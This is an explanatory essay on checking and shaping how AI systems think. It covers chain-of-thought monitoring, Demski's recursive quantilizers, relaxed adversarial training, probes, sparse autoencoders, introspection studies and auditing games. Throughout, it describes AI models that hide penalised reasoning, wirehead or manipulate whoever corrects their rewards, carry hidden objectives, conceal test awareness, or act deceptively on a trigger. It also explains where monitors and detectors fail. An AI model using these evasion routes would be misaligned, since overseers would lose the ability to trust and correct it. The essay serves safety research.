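Suppose a share *R* of the C answers that follow a suggestion were truly influenced by it, and a monitor reports an influence in a share *d* of the C answers. The monitor then catches between (*d* + *R* − 1)/*R* and *d*/*R* of the truly influenced answers, with these limits kept within 0 and 1. If *R* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.6, it could catch anywhere from 20% to 100% of them.

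An apparent improvement can therefore be ambiguous. For one small model on logic problems with suggested answers, training raised a score based on the upper limit by 12.45 points and lowered the corresponding score based on the lower limit by 6.22. The model may have learned to mention more of the suggestions that changed its answer, or to mention suggestions that made no difference.

### Should developers leave the chain of thought alone?

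Dragan and Popa give the accidental run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The evidence supports that policy well. In both Google's run and Baker's research, bad content became less visible when it was penalised, but the behaviour continued.

Neither tested a reward for being informative. Anwar and colleagues present their training as an addition to protecting the chain of thought from direct pressure. Their reward doesn't include a monitor's verdict or a list of forbidden thoughts, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. The reinforcement learning in *Learning to Be Monitored* comes closer to what a strict policy would rule out, because judges score the text, although they reward disclosure.

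The best argument for a strict policy is that unscored reasoning is more independent evidence. Training a model to write informative reasoning may produce a fuller account, but it also gives the developer more reason to question where that account came from. If the developer then finds nothing alarming, the model may have nothing to hide, or it may have learned what informative reasoning looks like. Anwar and colleagues looked for one sign of such learning, a greater ability to control the chain of thought, and found no meaningful increase on science questions after accounting for length.

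Their evidence is also narrower than Google's in that they worked mostly with failures they had created on purpose, in models well behind the leading ones. They leave open whether the gains would survive further training or pressure to evade a monitor, and whether they would appear in stronger agents that had started hiding things on their own. Other researchers had rewarded models directly for making a monitor more accurate and got only small, inconsistent gains.

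The chain of thought changes even when it isn't scored, because training on outputs and pressure to be brief both affect it. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is already shorter and leaves out more than its predecessor's. A developer could reasonably choose not to penalise bad thoughts, train for informativeness in a separate final stage, and keep the version from before that stage for comparison. If the two versions behaved alike but only the later one discussed its shortcuts, the training would have revealed shortcuts the earlier version was taking without discussing them. If the later version also behaved differently, the training would have changed more than the reasoning.

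Even if this worked perfectly, it would help a patient who objects to System C more than one who objects to System B. If B writes "I will send the plain reminder" in its reasoning, that predicts the plain reminder as well as any reasoning could. B would therefore get full marks even if it had first tried forty framings on its model of the patient, whether or not it mentioned them.

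## Can feedback on thinking carry over to cases no one has checked?

Suppose a nurse at the clinic could watch System B try its forty framings and mark the trials themselves as wrong. She would have time to inspect only a small share of B's work, so her marks would protect most patients only if they taught B to stop running such trials altogether.

If she inspects some cases and finds nothing wrong, that is weak evidence about the rest. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, works through a calculation of this kind in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). Suppose B has the same chance of misbehaving in every case, and the nurse has no idea what that chance is, so she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If she checks *n* cases and finds no problem, the chance that B misbehaves at least once in the next *m* cases is

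*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

This is about 99% if she checks 10,000 cases and B then handles a million, and about 1% if she checks a million and B then handles 10,000. Even these figures assume that the cases she checks are typical, but B might run its trials only on patients who have missed appointments, or only when it can tell that nobody is inspecting it.

### Why marking the answers may not be enough

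In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Abram Demski, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people can sometimes see what is wrong with a method without being able to fault its answers. His main examples are manipulation and wireheading. An AI wireheads if it takes control of its reward signal instead of doing what its designers wanted the signal to encourage. Demski claims that feedback on answers can't eliminate either problem.

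When a reader asked whether this was an established result, Demski replied that he hadn't found a citation for it and gave his reasoning instead. Suppose B gets a point whenever a patient presses a button marked "helpful". B might suppose that points go to messages that help patients, or to whatever makes patients press the button. These hypotheses usually agree, but now and then a flattered patient presses the button after a useless message. If such a press has a 10% chance under the "help" hypothesis and a 90% chance under the "button" hypothesis, one press multiplies the odds in favour of the button hypothesis by nine, and two multiply them by 81. The button hypothesis is right about where the points come from, so more data will make B more confident in it.

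The clinic could review the record and remove the undeserved points. But the hypothesis that points go to whatever the clinic ends up rewarding would fit the corrected record perfectly, and B could then gain by influencing whoever makes the corrections. Demski thinks manipulation comes from a similar idea, that people's values are whatever their feedback indicates. This idea predicts the feedback well, but it implies that an AI is never wrong to change the feedback.

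The clinic could use feedback on B's thinking to reject the hypothesis directly. It would tell B not to treat the button as its goal, even though that hypothesis predicts the points best.

Demski's argument is about a system that forms hypotheses about its reward and plans to earn more of it. Training might never produce such a system, since it can adjust a network's weights without the network representing rewards. But training can also favour manipulation directly, as it did when Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on ratings from simulated users. So the argument gives a good reason to want feedback on thinking, but it doesn't prove that nothing else could work.

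### Ruling out bad methods one at a time

A Bayesian system gives each hypothesis a probability and adjusts these probabilities as evidence comes in. A person can give feedback on the system's thinking by setting a bad hypothesis's probability to zero, but it is harder to determine how that feedback should affect similar hypotheses.

Suppose B is choosing among four methods of writing reminders. Three belong to one branch and test forty, ten and five framings respectively on a model of the patient. The fourth, on a separate branch, uses only the medical facts. The clinic discovers the forty-trial method and deletes it. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.8, so the system divides each by 0.8 to make them add up to 1 again. This raises the probability of the ten-trial method from 0.2 to 0.25, although that method deserves more suspicion than before.

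Demski's example is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that treats every computer program as a hypothesis and favours short ones. Programs that start with the same code form a branch, and when someone deletes one, the others in its branch become more probable. So a person would have to find and delete every bad program separately.

One repair is to add a second learner, a judge, that predicts what people would reject. Suppose the judge initially assigns equal probability to trials on a model of the patient being bad as a rule and being bad only in odd cases. If they are bad as a rule, people would reject 90% of the methods in the branch, and otherwise 10%. After one rejection, the probability that they are bad as a rule rises to 90%. The ten-trial method's chance of being bad therefore rises from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The rejection provides no information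 about the medical-facts method, which stays at 50%. The system then weights each method by its chance of being acceptable.

| Method | At first | After deletion alone | After deletion, with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty trials | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten trials | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Five trials | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.06 |
| Medical facts only | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.82 |

*Probability that the system gives each method, in an invented example.*

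### Who judges the judge?

The judge may have wrongly learned to reject only the trials that the nurse could recognise. It would then agree with every mark she has made but still let through trials in a form she can't recognise. Her feedback can't correct this, because it is about ways of writing reminders and not about how the judge decides. The clinic could add a second judge to check the first, but the second would itself be unchecked.

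Demski's answer is whole-process feedback, in which people can give feedback on every part of the system that can adapt, including the part that handles feedback. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, he adds that people should be able to judge a thought by everything that led to it. He also wants lessons to carry over between levels, because a pattern of thinking that is bad in a method is usually bad in a judge too.

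In a discussion of that essay, a commenter suggested a system that logs its thoughts, with a component that reads the log and modifies the system, occasionally including itself. Demski agreed that the problem might not take many years to solve, but said it is awkward because, if hypotheses can evaluate hypotheses, the system's trust in one may depend on how much it already trusts that same one. New evidence then changes trust in a hypothesis twice, first through the hypothesis's own predictions and again by changing trust in whatever evaluates it. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't account for the second effect.

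He also didn't want the system to treat any feedback as certain. It might learn that the nurse marks carelessly just before lunch, or that she sometimes uses "weird" to mean unusual and sometimes to mean bad. He modeled this on how children learn a language. They hear plenty of mistakes, and nobody can tell them all the rules, but they still learn what counts as correct.

In a 2021 review, Jérémy objects that language has no single standard of correctness, since journalists and novelists follow different norms. The same is true of thinking, since one patient may want an AI to understand her weaknesses while another finds this intrusive. Jérémy also finds none of Demski's ways of ending the regress satisfying. A system that judges itself depends heavily on its starting assumptions, and two such systems might never reach the same conclusions. But Jérémy accepts that a research agenda can be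 useful before it has solved its own problems.

### Recursive quantilizers

Demski's first attempt at such a system builds on the quantilizer. Somebody has to give a quantilizer its scoring rule, its source of ordinary options and the top-scoring fraction it draws from, and Demski wanted a system that could learn all three. He therefore has it choose between candidate programs. Each candidate supplies an answer to the user's problem, along with a scoring rule, a source of options and a fraction of its own. The procedure is roughly this:

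1. People provide a starting collection of candidates, with a probability for each.
2. The system draws three candidates. It takes the scoring rule from one, the source of options from another and the fraction from the last.
3. It runs a quantilizer with these settings, which picks a new candidate.
4. It does this many times, then uses the new candidates as the material for another round.
5. When a further round no longer changes the mix of candidates, it draws one and uses its answer.

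Each new candidate depends on three from the round before, so a single answer after ten rounds depends on 3^10 = 59,049 starting candidates. Demski acknowledges that the procedure needs a huge amount of computation and offers it only as a proof of concept.

Feedback on thinking works through the candidates' scoring rules, which can examine other candidates' code. The clinic could teach candidates to give a low score to any program that tests messages on a model of the patient. Evidence against such a program also counts against any candidate whose scoring rule favoured it.

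Demski concedes two failures. First, the system uses a fixed rule to convert each piece of feedback into a change of probabilities, so it can't reinterpret the nurse's feedback later, no matter how much it learns about her.

The other failure is that feedback may not reach the whole process. Harmful candidates in the starting collection could select successors that look innocent but contain subtle bugs, and then drop out. People who inspect the final candidates would not find the harmful ones to rate them lower. They could delete harmful candidates from the starting collection, but because no scoring rule selected those candidates, deleting them would teach the system nothing about similar ones.

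In *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), Demski tries to fix both problems. People label whole programs as "ok" or "bad", and can also mark individual steps as a program runs. The first round takes this feedback literally, so people can always rule out behaviour they have seen and disliked. Later rounds may interpret the same feedback more intelligently.

But repeating a quantilizer multiplies its risk. If each round chooses from the top tenth and the chance of a disaster starts at 1 in 10,000, it could rise to as much as 1 in 1,000 after one round, 1 in 100 after two and 1 in 10 after three. After four rounds there is no guarantee. Demski hoped that each round would produce better judges, which would catch more of the dangers. If every round carried half the risk of the one before, the total would stay below twice the risk of the first round. However, he couldn't show that judges would improve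 this quickly, and since the system would estimate the risk itself, one bad estimate could lead to disaster. He had begun to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. He kept working on the wider problem in his series *Pointing at Normativity*, which grew to ten posts over about four years.

### Does feedback have to reach every level?

Rohin Shah doubted that people could give the feedback this approach relies on. Most people can say whether B should frighten a patient, but assessing a rule for choosing between judges of B's thoughts is much harder. Shah expects people who reason this abstractly to miss things that would be obvious in a concrete case. He also asked why a system should have more than five levels if nobody can give useful feedback beyond the fifth.

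Demski replied that the system has to be able to use feedback at any level, but people don't have to supply it at every level. The system could work out from their concrete judgements what they would say about more abstract questions if they could hold more in their heads. He also wanted a general solution because he thought the same problems had reappeared each time researchers moved them up a level.

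Shah also thought feedback might only need to be good enough to give a system a reasonable idea of what it means to be helpful, which the system could refine later. A training method can be cruder than the system it produces, so a simple and slightly wrong rule for interpreting feedback might still yield a network that interprets people well. Shah preferred a method whose failures people could notice and fix, and didn't think researchers needed one that works for arbitrarily capable AI. For instance, an AI could fall back on a safe default outside a list of approved situations, and people could extend the list over time.

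Demski answered that an AI only slightly more capable than any human could do subtle damage, such as steering safety research in the wrong direction. In his view, "it's probably fine" should never be part of a safety argument.

Much depends on whether people would notice a failure in time. They probably would if B's messages started to frighten patients. But if B moved its trials into a form that the judge didn't recognise, the messages might not change at all. For a patient who objects to the trials themselves, feedback is good enough only if somebody can see the trials.

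Demski accepts that this is an obstacle for his approach too. People can only judge thinking they understand, so the system would have to extend lessons from simple examples to thinking that nobody can follow. It would also have to start out benign enough not to distort those lessons. A straightforward version would have to run a suspect program to judge it, even if it rated the program as very unlikely to be good. One run might be enough for a program to break out of its surroundings, and if the program amounted to a person, just running it could be mind crime.

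### Penalising what an AI would do

Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training is an alternative way to deal with unchecked cases. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, and developers penalise the model for what it does. This fails when the adversary can't produce the dangerous input. For example, a deceptive model could behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody has published. The model could easily check them by multiplying, but no adversary could find them during training.

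Paul Christiano therefore suggested that the adversary should only have to describe the dangerous situation, for example as "an input that contains the factors". An overseer then estimates how likely the situation α is, and how likely the model would be to behave unacceptably in it. Hubinger's penalty is roughly the largest value of

*P*(α) × *P*(unacceptable behaviour | α)

that the adversary can find. If the factors have a 1% chance of turning up and the model would then misbehave 90% of the time, the penalty is at least 0.9%.

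The overseer can't run the case, so it has to examine the model's internals to predict what the model would do. Hubinger proposes that the overseer be a person who can consult the model itself. A bad model would give bad advice about itself, so one of his suggestions is to consult an earlier version, from before the model could have learned to deceive anyone. If a fault appeared somewhere in the last 1,000 training steps, ten checks would locate it, because each check halves the range. The developers could then retrain from just before that point.

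An overseer that can't tell what a model would do should remain uncertain, so the method penalises models that are hard to understand. It can succeed only if developers can find a capable model that is transparent enough for the overseer to confirm it is acceptable. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition.

Relaxed adversarial training, though, evaluates a model's behaviour and uses its thinking mainly to predict that behaviour. If B would never send a harmful message, the training would not penalise it for its forty trials unless the developers decided that the trials themselves were unacceptable.

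### Changing a network's activations during training

Recursive quantilizers and relaxed adversarial training exist only as designs. Researchers have tried simpler methods on real networks, using the networks' activations during training to influence how they think. These methods rely on the finding that many concepts correspond to directions among the activations, where a larger value along a direction means more of that concept.

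In 2025 Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes an unwanted concept while a model learns a new task. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, they replace *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.

For example, if a model's activations are *h* = (3, 4) and a concept's direction is *v* = (1, 0), removing the concept leaves (0, 4). Training can't use a concept that is always zero, and after training the model runs without this restriction.

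Other researchers had found that models that learn to write insecure code may also start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Casademunt and colleagues used this effect for their main test. When they removed directions that seemed related to the malice, such answers became about ten times rarer, and the model did no worse on its training task. They hadn't used any of the unrelated questions in training, so the improvement carried over to new cases. However, someone first had to recognise which directions to remove, and the researchers judged success by the model's answers, not by whether its thinking had changed as they intended.

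Persona vectors apply a similar idea to character traits. Lambert explains that researchers start with a description of a trait in ordinary words, then compare responses that show the trait with responses that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Subtracting it from a finished model's activations can suppress the trait.

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues also tried adding the vector during training, on data that would normally make a model more sycophantic, more malicious or more inclined to invent facts. This can keep the model from learning those traits. Suppose the data would push the activations four units towards sycophancy. If the researchers add those four units themselves, training does little to build them into the weights, and the sycophancy largely disappears when they stop adding the vector. In two small models, this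 "preventative steering" kept the traits down, according to ratings by another model. It also preserved general abilities better than subtracting the vector after training.

Feedback can carry over to ways of thinking that nobody meant to change, so it's important to test whether a change that targets one trait also affects others. According to *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), the earlier work didn't evaluate whether steered models still refuse harmful requests, even though researchers know that steering activations can have unintended effects on safety. The paper tests this in the same two models and a larger one, using three safety benchmarks.

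### Turning activations into a reward

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used scores based on activations to train the language model Gemma-3-12B to invent fewer facts. A stronger model with web search checked Gemma's claims and its attempts to correct them, and the researchers trained probes to predict these verdicts from activations. During Gemma's training, when a probe flagged a claim as doubtful, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it, and other probes scored the retractions and corrections. Scoring with probes cost about $3,800 over 300 training steps, while having the stronger model check everything would have cost an estimated $344,000.

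The complete system made Gemma 58% less likely to invent facts, but most of that reduction came from correcting its text as it wrote. Inserting corrections led Gemma to invent fewer facts in the text that followed, which accounted for 35 of the 58 points, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13. Only the remaining 10 points came from a change in what Gemma wrote without help.

Those 10 points are the best measure of how far the feedback carried over, because the training had rewarded Gemma for handling doubtful claims, not for its first drafts. Gemma made almost as many claims as before (63.4 per answer, down from 63.6), so it hadn't simply become more cautious. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks changed by at most two points. But the test questions resembled the training questions, and the stronger model that labelled the training data also graded the results.

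Training a model against a detector can teach the model to evade it, which makes the detector less useful afterwards. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues ran their probes on activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it read text written by the version being trained. They found that the probes still worked after training, but accept that further training might change this.

Because of this precaution, the reward depends on how the frozen copy reads the text, not on how the new version wrote it. The method is therefore still output-only training, even though it uses activations.

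Concept ablation comes closer to what the patient wants because it acts on the computation of the model being trained. Researchers could test whether it would help her by finding the direction B uses to predict a patient's reactions and removing it while B learns to write appointment reminders. They would then check whether B still predicts her reactions when it writes to her about her bills or diet.

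## How could anyone check that an AI thinks as asked?

Suppose the clinic trains System B to stop testing messages on a model of the patient, and she asks how anyone knows that it has stopped. No single record can show this. The clinic would have to account for everything B computed, because the tests could be anywhere in it. If she had instead wanted B to check her allergies before each message, the clinic could show her a record of B doing it.

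Most process preferences are prohibitions like this one. Even a request for legible reasoning contains a prohibition, since it asks B to do no important reasoning outside the text. Observing one violation proves that B broke the rule, but observing none only makes a violation less likely. How much less likely depends on how good the observer is at noticing violations.

### Does Rice's theorem rule out checking?

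A theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 may seem to make checking how an AI thinks hopeless. Let φₑ be the function that program *e* computes, which may be partial, meaning that *e* runs forever on some inputs. Let *P* be any set of computable partial functions that contains at least one of them but not all. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly determine in finite time, for every program *e*, whether φₑ is in *P*.

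No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it would ever send a frightening message. Suppose one could. For any program *M* and input *w*, one could write a new program that runs *M* on *w* and then, if *M* stops, sends a frightening message. The new program sends one exactly when *M* stops on *w*, so the algorithm could tell whether any program stops on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

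Rice's theorem is about behaviour, or *f*, so two programs that compute the same function are either both in *P* or both outside it. If A and B send the same messages on every input, the theorem doesn't cover a property that only B has. It also doesn't settle questions about a given run. Anyone can check whether a program reaches a certain instruction within its first million steps on a particular input by running it for a million steps. The theorem also leaves open whether people can verify one particular program, or a class of programs designed to be easy to check.

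But some questions about process are undecidable too, such as whether an arbitrary program ever reaches a given instruction. The clinic could record every activation in one of B's runs, but it wouldn't know what to look for, because nobody has worked out which patterns of activations amount to testing a message on a model of a patient.

### Testing what the system does

The easiest evidence to get comes from varying B's inputs. An investigator could tell B that a patient is terrified of hospitals, then remove that detail and see whether the message changes. If it does, B used the detail, but if it doesn't, B may have either ignored the detail or considered it at length and settled on the same message.

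In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well investigations uncover behaviours that researchers have deliberately hidden in a model. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text.

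The agent's success depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples, and hardly at all if those models had also received the stronger training against confessing.

Each of the 14 behaviours affects what a model writes in some situation, so an investigator who finds that situation can detect the behaviour. If B's trials never change a message, behavioural tests can't detect them, because such tests can catch a forbidden process only through its side effects.

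### Asking the model

The clinic could also ask B whether it ran any trials. The answer would be useful only if it depended on what B had actually computed. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four criteria for a report of this kind:

- It is accurate.
- It would have been different if the internal state had been different.
- The model didn't work it out by reading its own earlier output.
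- It comes from an internal representation of the state, and isn't just the state pushing a word into the answer.

The last criterion is the hardest to test. If researchers stimulate the activations for "love" and ask a model what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because that word has become more likely. Lindsey therefore asked models whether they noticed an injected thought, and injected one by adding a pattern of activations associated with some concept while the model was answering.

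At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed an injected concept and named it about 20% of the time. The released Claude models in the study made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. In one of the odder failures, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, made the task easier to score. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled positions in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model to pick the position or answer "none". Three open models averaged 44%, 54% and 66% accuracy on runs with an injection, where guessing a position at random would score 10%. On runs without one, they correctly answered "none" between 63% and 89% of the time. However, the researchers had kept only the concepts that worked best in earlier trials.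 The results also varied with the labels, and one model correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time when the positions were labelled with digits in shuffled order.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no such ability. He altered the computations of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. He scored their answers by the chance that a model rates an altered run higher than an unaltered one, so guessing scores 0.5. Over more than 11,000 paired trials, the models scored about 0.5007. Yet the activations contained the information in the two models he checked, where a probe detected the alteration with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. A model he had trained to report alterations was almost always right, even about kinds of alteration it hadn't trained on.

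Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what these studies changed and what they tested. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a model's answers can carry information about concepts injected earlier in a conversation, but only under some prompts. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected "pain" state changed a model's behaviour and remained detectable where its answer formed, but the model's rate of reporting pain exceeded the rate in matched control runs only once, by 2.2 percentage points.

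Models may be better at describing their settled tendencies. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained models to make choices by weighing several attributes according to randomly generated weights. The models could report those weights fairly well. Training them to report the weights made their reports more accurate, including reports of weights they had before the experiment. B might similarly be able to report how much a patient's anxiety usually affects its choice of message, but that report wouldn't show whether it ran trials last Tuesday.

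None of these experiments involved asking a model whether it had searched through options and rejected some. Even if B could report its trials as well as Opus 4.1 reported injected concepts, a "no" would be weak evidence that it hadn't run any. Suppose B is equally likely to have run trials or not, reports them 20% of the time when it has, and never reports trials it didn't run. After a "no", the chance that it ran them is still 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. This also assumes that B tries to answer honestly.

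### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought is usually better evidence than an answer to a later question, because the model writes it while it works. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors catch more misbehaviour when they can read the chain of thought than when they see only the model's actions. The paper also reports that it helps to ask the model follow-up questions and show the monitor the reasoning the model writes before answering.

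The text an AI writes can also leave out some of its thinking. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examined how often Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested during 16 safety and ability tests. The study compared what Opus wrote with descriptions of its activations by another model trained to write them. In 10 of the 16 tests, more than 5% of the transcripts had descriptions indicating that Opus thought it was being tested. In 7 of those 10 tests, Opus never mentioned this in writing.

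The researchers set the threshold at 5% because the same method flagged 4% of ordinary coding conversations. They couldn't observe what Opus believed, but the measure changed as expected when they made the tests more realistic or altered the relevant activations.

A sentence like "let me try a more alarming version" in B's chain of thought could reveal a violation. A chain of thought without such sentences rules out only the attempts that B would have had to write down, and models can now do much more without writing anything than they used to.

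### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Reading the activations directly avoids relying on what B chooses to write. A probe is the simplest tool. It multiplies each number in the activations *h* by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*P*(violation) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where σ here is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This is cheap enough to run constantly. But to train the probe, the clinic would need examples of runs in which B did and did not test messages on a model of a patient, with correct labels. It would have to create them, perhaps by ordering B to run trials, and the probe might then learn to recognise the order instead of the trials. A probe that passes every test on such examples could still miss a kind of trial that nobody thought to include.

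Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. They express each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a pattern, usually called a feature, and each *a* measures how strongly it is present. A common form of training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(|*a*₁| + |*a*₂| + …),

where *ĥ* is the reconstruction. The first part rewards accuracy, and the second pushes most of the *a*'s to zero. People then look at the texts in which a feature is strongest and try to name it. B's activations might turn out to combine features for appointments, fasting and worry.

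Features can reveal a process that a model's reply doesn't show. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculator they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while Opus read the question, and this feature influenced the answer more than the calculator's result did. Opus had evidently worked out the sum itself before it used the tool.

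A sparse autoencoder can miss anything its dictionary has no pattern for. "Worry" might appear as a feature, but "testing this message on a model of her" is a sequence of operations, which a dictionary of patterns at one moment may not capture. In *AuditBench*, sparse autoencoders gave Sheshadri and colleagues' agent little help with any kind of model.

### Describing activations in words

The descriptions of Opus came from a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. The first receives a list of activations and writes a short description. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards both for a close match, measured by the share of variation that the reconstruction explains:

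1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The researchers tested whether the descriptions capture something that the model uses. When Opus had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Opus's own activations. In about half of their attempts, Opus then ended the poem with "mouse" or "house".

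The method can also reveal what a model infers about people. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a small model to judge a blogger's age, an essay writer's native language or the period of a book. The model did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the original text for almost every wording of the question. So if a patient asks such a model what it has inferred about her, the answer could leave out much of what the model represents.

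Anthropic already uses these descriptions to examine models before release, but they often contain false details. A description of a text about Korean history might name a source that the text never mentions. Broad themes and claims that recur from one word to the next are more reliable. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding accurate ones for a short period at the end of training. Rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague.

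A description can also identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

The patient may also want to know whether B would have written something different if she were less anxious. Bazzani and Mossing cite evidence that activation descriptions are no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest activations may contain little information about such hypothetical cases.

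Prohibitions are particularly hard to check because the descriptions use so many tokens. Each one takes about 500, so describing every token of a 10,000-token run would take five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer runs in full, and in their study of test awareness they sampled only 50 tokens from each transcript. In one test, this sampling missed awareness that Opus had stated in writing. If an AI briefly tried a prohibited approach during a long run, that would be just as easy to miss.

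### The auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested several of these methods together in an auditing game. They trained a model to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams of researchers to find it.

The model's training began with invented research papers about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One bias was toward recipes that contain chocolate, and another was against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. Its underlying objective was to do whatever its training indicated reward models would score highly, including acting on the five biases it had not been trained to act on.

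Marks and colleagues reported that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth could only talk to the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later repeated the exercise on a similar model, with AI agents as the investigators. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably allowed. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions that linked the choice to known biases of reward models. The results depended on which layer of the network the researchers examined. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

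The game is encouraging because the teams had to discover what was wrong, whereas a probe can only confirm a suspicion that someone already has. But the game doesn't give a detection rate. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which describes a similar game about models that deliberately do badly on tests, acknowledges that ten models and a single team of investigators can't provide quantitative guarantees. The teams in the Marks game also knew there was something to find, so they had a reason to keep looking. Investigators who examined B and found nothing wouldn't know whether they had missed something, as the fourth team did.

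### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate detector can be hard to use if violations are rare. Suppose B breaks the rule in 1 run in 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of violations but also raises a false alarm in 1% of innocent runs. Over a million runs:

- B breaks the rule 1,000 times, and the detector catches 950 of these.
- B keeps the rule 999,000 times, and the detector raises an alarm in 9,990 of these.

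Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are real, or about 9%. In general, if *p* is the share of runs that break the rule, *s* the share of violations caught and *r* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*r*).

The clinic's staff would have to investigate about eleven alarms to find one violation, and might stop taking the alarms seriously. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. If the clinic added a second, independent detector with the same accuracy, about 90% of the alarms that both confirmed would be real. But two probes that read the same activations probably make many of the same mistakes, so the clinic would do better to combine a probe with a different kind of check, such as reading the chain of thought.

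If the detector raises no alarm, the chance that B broke the rule in that run falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. This may satisfy a patient who worries about manipulation. It is less satisfactory if each violation might create and destroy someone who can suffer, because the detector would still miss 50 violations in a million runs. These figures also assume that the detector catches 95% of real violations, but the clinic could have measured that rate only on violations it had staged.

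### Limiting what the system can do

The clinic could make trials impossible instead of trying to recognise them. It would then only need to check that the limit was in place.

One way is to restrict what B receives. If B gets only the date of the blood test and the instruction not to eat, it can't build a model of this patient's worries, because it has no information about them. In the notation of mutual information, if *S* stands for the facts about her, *X* for B's input and *H* for its activations, then

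*I*(*S*; *H*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *X*),

provided that B has no other source of information about her. Processing an input can't add facts that the input doesn't contain. B could still have a general model of anxious patients, which it learned in training, and test its messages on that.

Another way is to limit B's computing time. A record of how long a run took could then show that it was too short for forty trials, without anyone having to interpret B's activations. This can't rule out a search that happened during training.

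Developers could also limit how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, but outsiders can't easily check a company's claims about this. Redwood Research proposes that companies publish independently verified reports of their models' "opaque serial depth", roughly how many steps in a row a model can take without passing through readable text. The reports would cover general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, including those used only internally. Interviews with employees and a way for staff to report false statements could be enough for evaluators to verify the reports without seeing the models' designs.

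### Tests that may err in only one direction

People can use a limit on computation to clear a run that nobody understands. Yudkowsky wanted to use a nonperson predicate the same way, as long as it never cleared a person. In his 2015 definition, the predicate returns either "Don't know" or "Definitely not a person".

The problem is much easier in principle if a checker can answer "don't know". Rice's theorem rules out a method that always gives the right answer about every program's behaviour, but not one that sometimes declines to answer and is right whenever it does answer. Many programming languages rely on such checks, which reject some harmless programs in order to exclude every program with a certain type of error.

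Yudkowsky pointed out that people could use several such tests together, because a computation that passes any one of them is safe to run. He hoped that quick tests would clear the great majority of an AI's models, leaving slower tests for models of actual people. This works only if no test ever wrongly clears a person, since the errors add up. If each of ten tests wrongly cleared 1 person in 10,000, together they could wrongly clear as many as 10 in 10,000.

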